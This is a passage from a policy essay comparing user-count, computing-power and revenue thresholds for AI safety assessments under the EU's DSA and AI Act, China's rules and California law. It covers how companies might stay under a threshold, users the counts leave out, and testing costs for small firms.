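A lower threshold reduces the delay. At the same rate of growth, a chatbot would pass China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users almost three years before it passed 45 million. If it seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would have harmed about ten people at the lower threshold and 4,500 at the higher one. An assessment at 100,000 users could therefore find fairly common harms while few people had been harmed, but the provider would learn little from it about a harm that affects one user in a million. The Chinese trigger resembles a stage in a staged release, but the rules do not require a service to stop admitting new users until the assessment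 is finished.

Developers know how much computing power a model will use long before they know how many users it will have, because they have to reserve the computing power before training. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. Computing power therefore works better than user numbers as a trigger for protections during training or a first set of tests.

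The timing problem is much smaller when a new model goes into an existing product. OpenAI, for example, knew roughly how many people would get its GPT-4o update. A law could use a product's current audience to decide how much testing each new version needs before release. The DSA partly does this, because a designated service must assess risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. How far this rule applies to ChatGPT updates will depend largely on whether the Commission treats a new model as such a feature.

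### The jump at the threshold

A service with 44 million users in the EU and one with 46 million pose similar risks, but the DSA requires a yearly audit only for the second. If testing grew with the square root of use, as in some of the cost calculations, the second service would need only about 2% more tests than the first.

The jump in duties at 45 million users gives companies a reason, at least in theory, to stay below that number. Suppose the extra duties cost a company $10 million a year and it earns $2 a year from each user. It would need 5 million more users to cover the cost, so it would be better off just below 45 million than anywhere between 45 and 50 million. To stay below the threshold, it could close registration for a while or divide its users between two services. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that companies report their own numbers, so a company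 might also choose a counting method that gives a lower figure.

This is not a concern for ChatGPT, which has over three times the required number of users. It could matter for a service like the gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, with 46.6 million users. The Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year, so Roblox could lose its designation if its user count fell by about 3.5% and stayed there for that long.

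A regulator could replace the single threshold with several smaller steps. For example, a service might need a basic assessment at 100,000 users, a larger one at a million and an outside audit at ten million. Each step would cost less, so companies would gain less by avoiding it. More steps would also mean more disputes over how to count users. Even China's fairly simple rule uses two measures, registered and active users, because people may register and never return.

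Computing thresholds create a similar jump. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and avoid the AI Act's presumption, though the Commission could still designate the model. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting an audience, but developers can also improve a model with little extra training.

### People the count leaves out

Companies often build their products on another developer's model. Suppose a developer has 20 million EU users of its own chatbot and supplies the same model to 50 other companies, each with 2 million EU customers. A defect in the model could reach up to 120 million people, although no single product has close to 45 million users.

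The threshold of 10,000 business users in the AI Act's Annex XIII is an attempt to deal with this, but the model in the example, with 50 companies, would not meet it. A model used by 10,000 one-person businesses would, although a defect might affect far fewer people. A better measure would be the number of people who use any product built on the model. To calculate it, the developer would need figures from its business customers, who may not want to share them, and would have to avoid counting the same person twice.

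Some AI systems have hardly any human users. Under any law that counts members of the public, Anthropic's internal agents would have no reach. Counting actions would include these agents, but the regulator would have to exclude trivial actions.

A legal threshold based on user numbers can also miss widely used services if the law defines the services it covers too narrowly. ChatGPT came under the DSA's strictest rules because it searches the web. A companion chatbot that didn't search the web or let users publish anything might escape these rules even with 100 million users.

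### What computing power leaves out

The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do, and so to its danger, but not to how many people will use it or who they are. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about one-fourteenth of the EU threshold. Yet Angell and colleagues found that it would answer most harmful requests if asked often enough. A company could put it in an app with tens of millions of users without coming near either computing threshold.

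The thresholds also become a poorer guide to danger as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation models with an eighth of the computation. California's legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation (reproduced in ETO, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

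Revenue is an even poorer measure of danger. A new company may have a very capable model before it has earned almost anything, and a company with billions in revenue may have a model no better than its rivals'. Revenue does show whether a developer can afford outside evaluators and full-time safety staff, so it is a sensible way to decide who pays for expensive duties.

Testing directly for dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but a regulator can't use test results to decide which models to test. Computing power can serve as the first filter because it is easy to measure, and test results can then determine what happens next.

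### No threshold measures variety

All of the user thresholds count every user equally. A service with 90,000 monthly users would fall below China's threshold even if all of them were teenagers in distress, while a service with 110,000 healthy adults would exceed it. Other provisions in the Chinese rules partly make up for this. They forbid virtual partners and relatives for anyone under 18 and require a special mode for minors. They also require technical measures and staff suited to the service's type, scale and users.

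In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. They want the law to consider users' mental condition too. This would fit the evidence that a model can handle one kind of mental-health crisis much worse than another, but it would also require providers to collect or infer sensitive health information about their users.

A trigger based on changes in the audience might be easier to apply. The law could require a developer to run separate tests before offering a system in a new language, opening it to children or marketing it for medical advice. The duty would then grow with the variety of users, and the developer would know in advance when it applied, because the developer mostly makes these decisions itself. But people also use general chatbots in languages and for purposes that the developer never advertised, so the law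 would need a second trigger for groups that appear in the usage logs.

### Combining the triggers

Each trigger suits a different stage and kind of test. Computing power or early signs of a dangerous ability could trigger tests and stronger security during training. Launching a product or making a major change to it could trigger basic tests for ordinary faults and separate tests for the groups it is meant to serve. The number of users could then determine how closely the developer must monitor the product after release and how many tests it must run before each new version.

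Laws that combined several triggers for testing would cover more of the risks than laws that relied on any single measure. A computing threshold would cover a powerful model that nobody outside the company had used, and a user threshold would cover a weak model in a very popular app. China's rules and the EU's code of practice already combine several triggers, although neither bases the number of tests on the number of users.

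Combining triggers makes the law more complicated. OpenAI will soon have duties under both the DSA and the AI Act, and Mondaq's article on the designation warns that the two sets of duties do not correspond exactly. A regulator could reduce duplication by accepting one set of test results for both laws, as long as the tests covered the risks each law addresses.

The cost to small firms is a more serious objection. A $50,000 assessment costs 50 cents per user for a service with 100,000 users and about a tenth of a cent for one with 45 million. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a post on the software blog The Build, estimates that California's old threshold covered perhaps a dozen companies, all with compliance departments. It argues that the act now also applies to one person who adapts an image model and publishes it for anyone to download. The penalty is $5,000 per violation,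 and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted a month would cost about $150,000.

California could more easily extend this labeling duty to small developers because labels are much cheaper than safety tests. SB 1000 also lets a developer rely on a qualifying outside company for the checking tool, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). A safety-testing law could similarly let a small firm that builds on a tested model submit the original developer's results for the parts it has not changed.

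Exempting small firms from testing would save them money but leave their customers less protected than a large company's. The H/N rule has the same problem when N is small. Public funding could cover part of the cost of testing. China's rules encourage providers to use a government-backed test environment. A shared set of prompts for common harms in each language would also spare each firm from writing its own, though small firms would still have to pay fluent speakers to check the answers.
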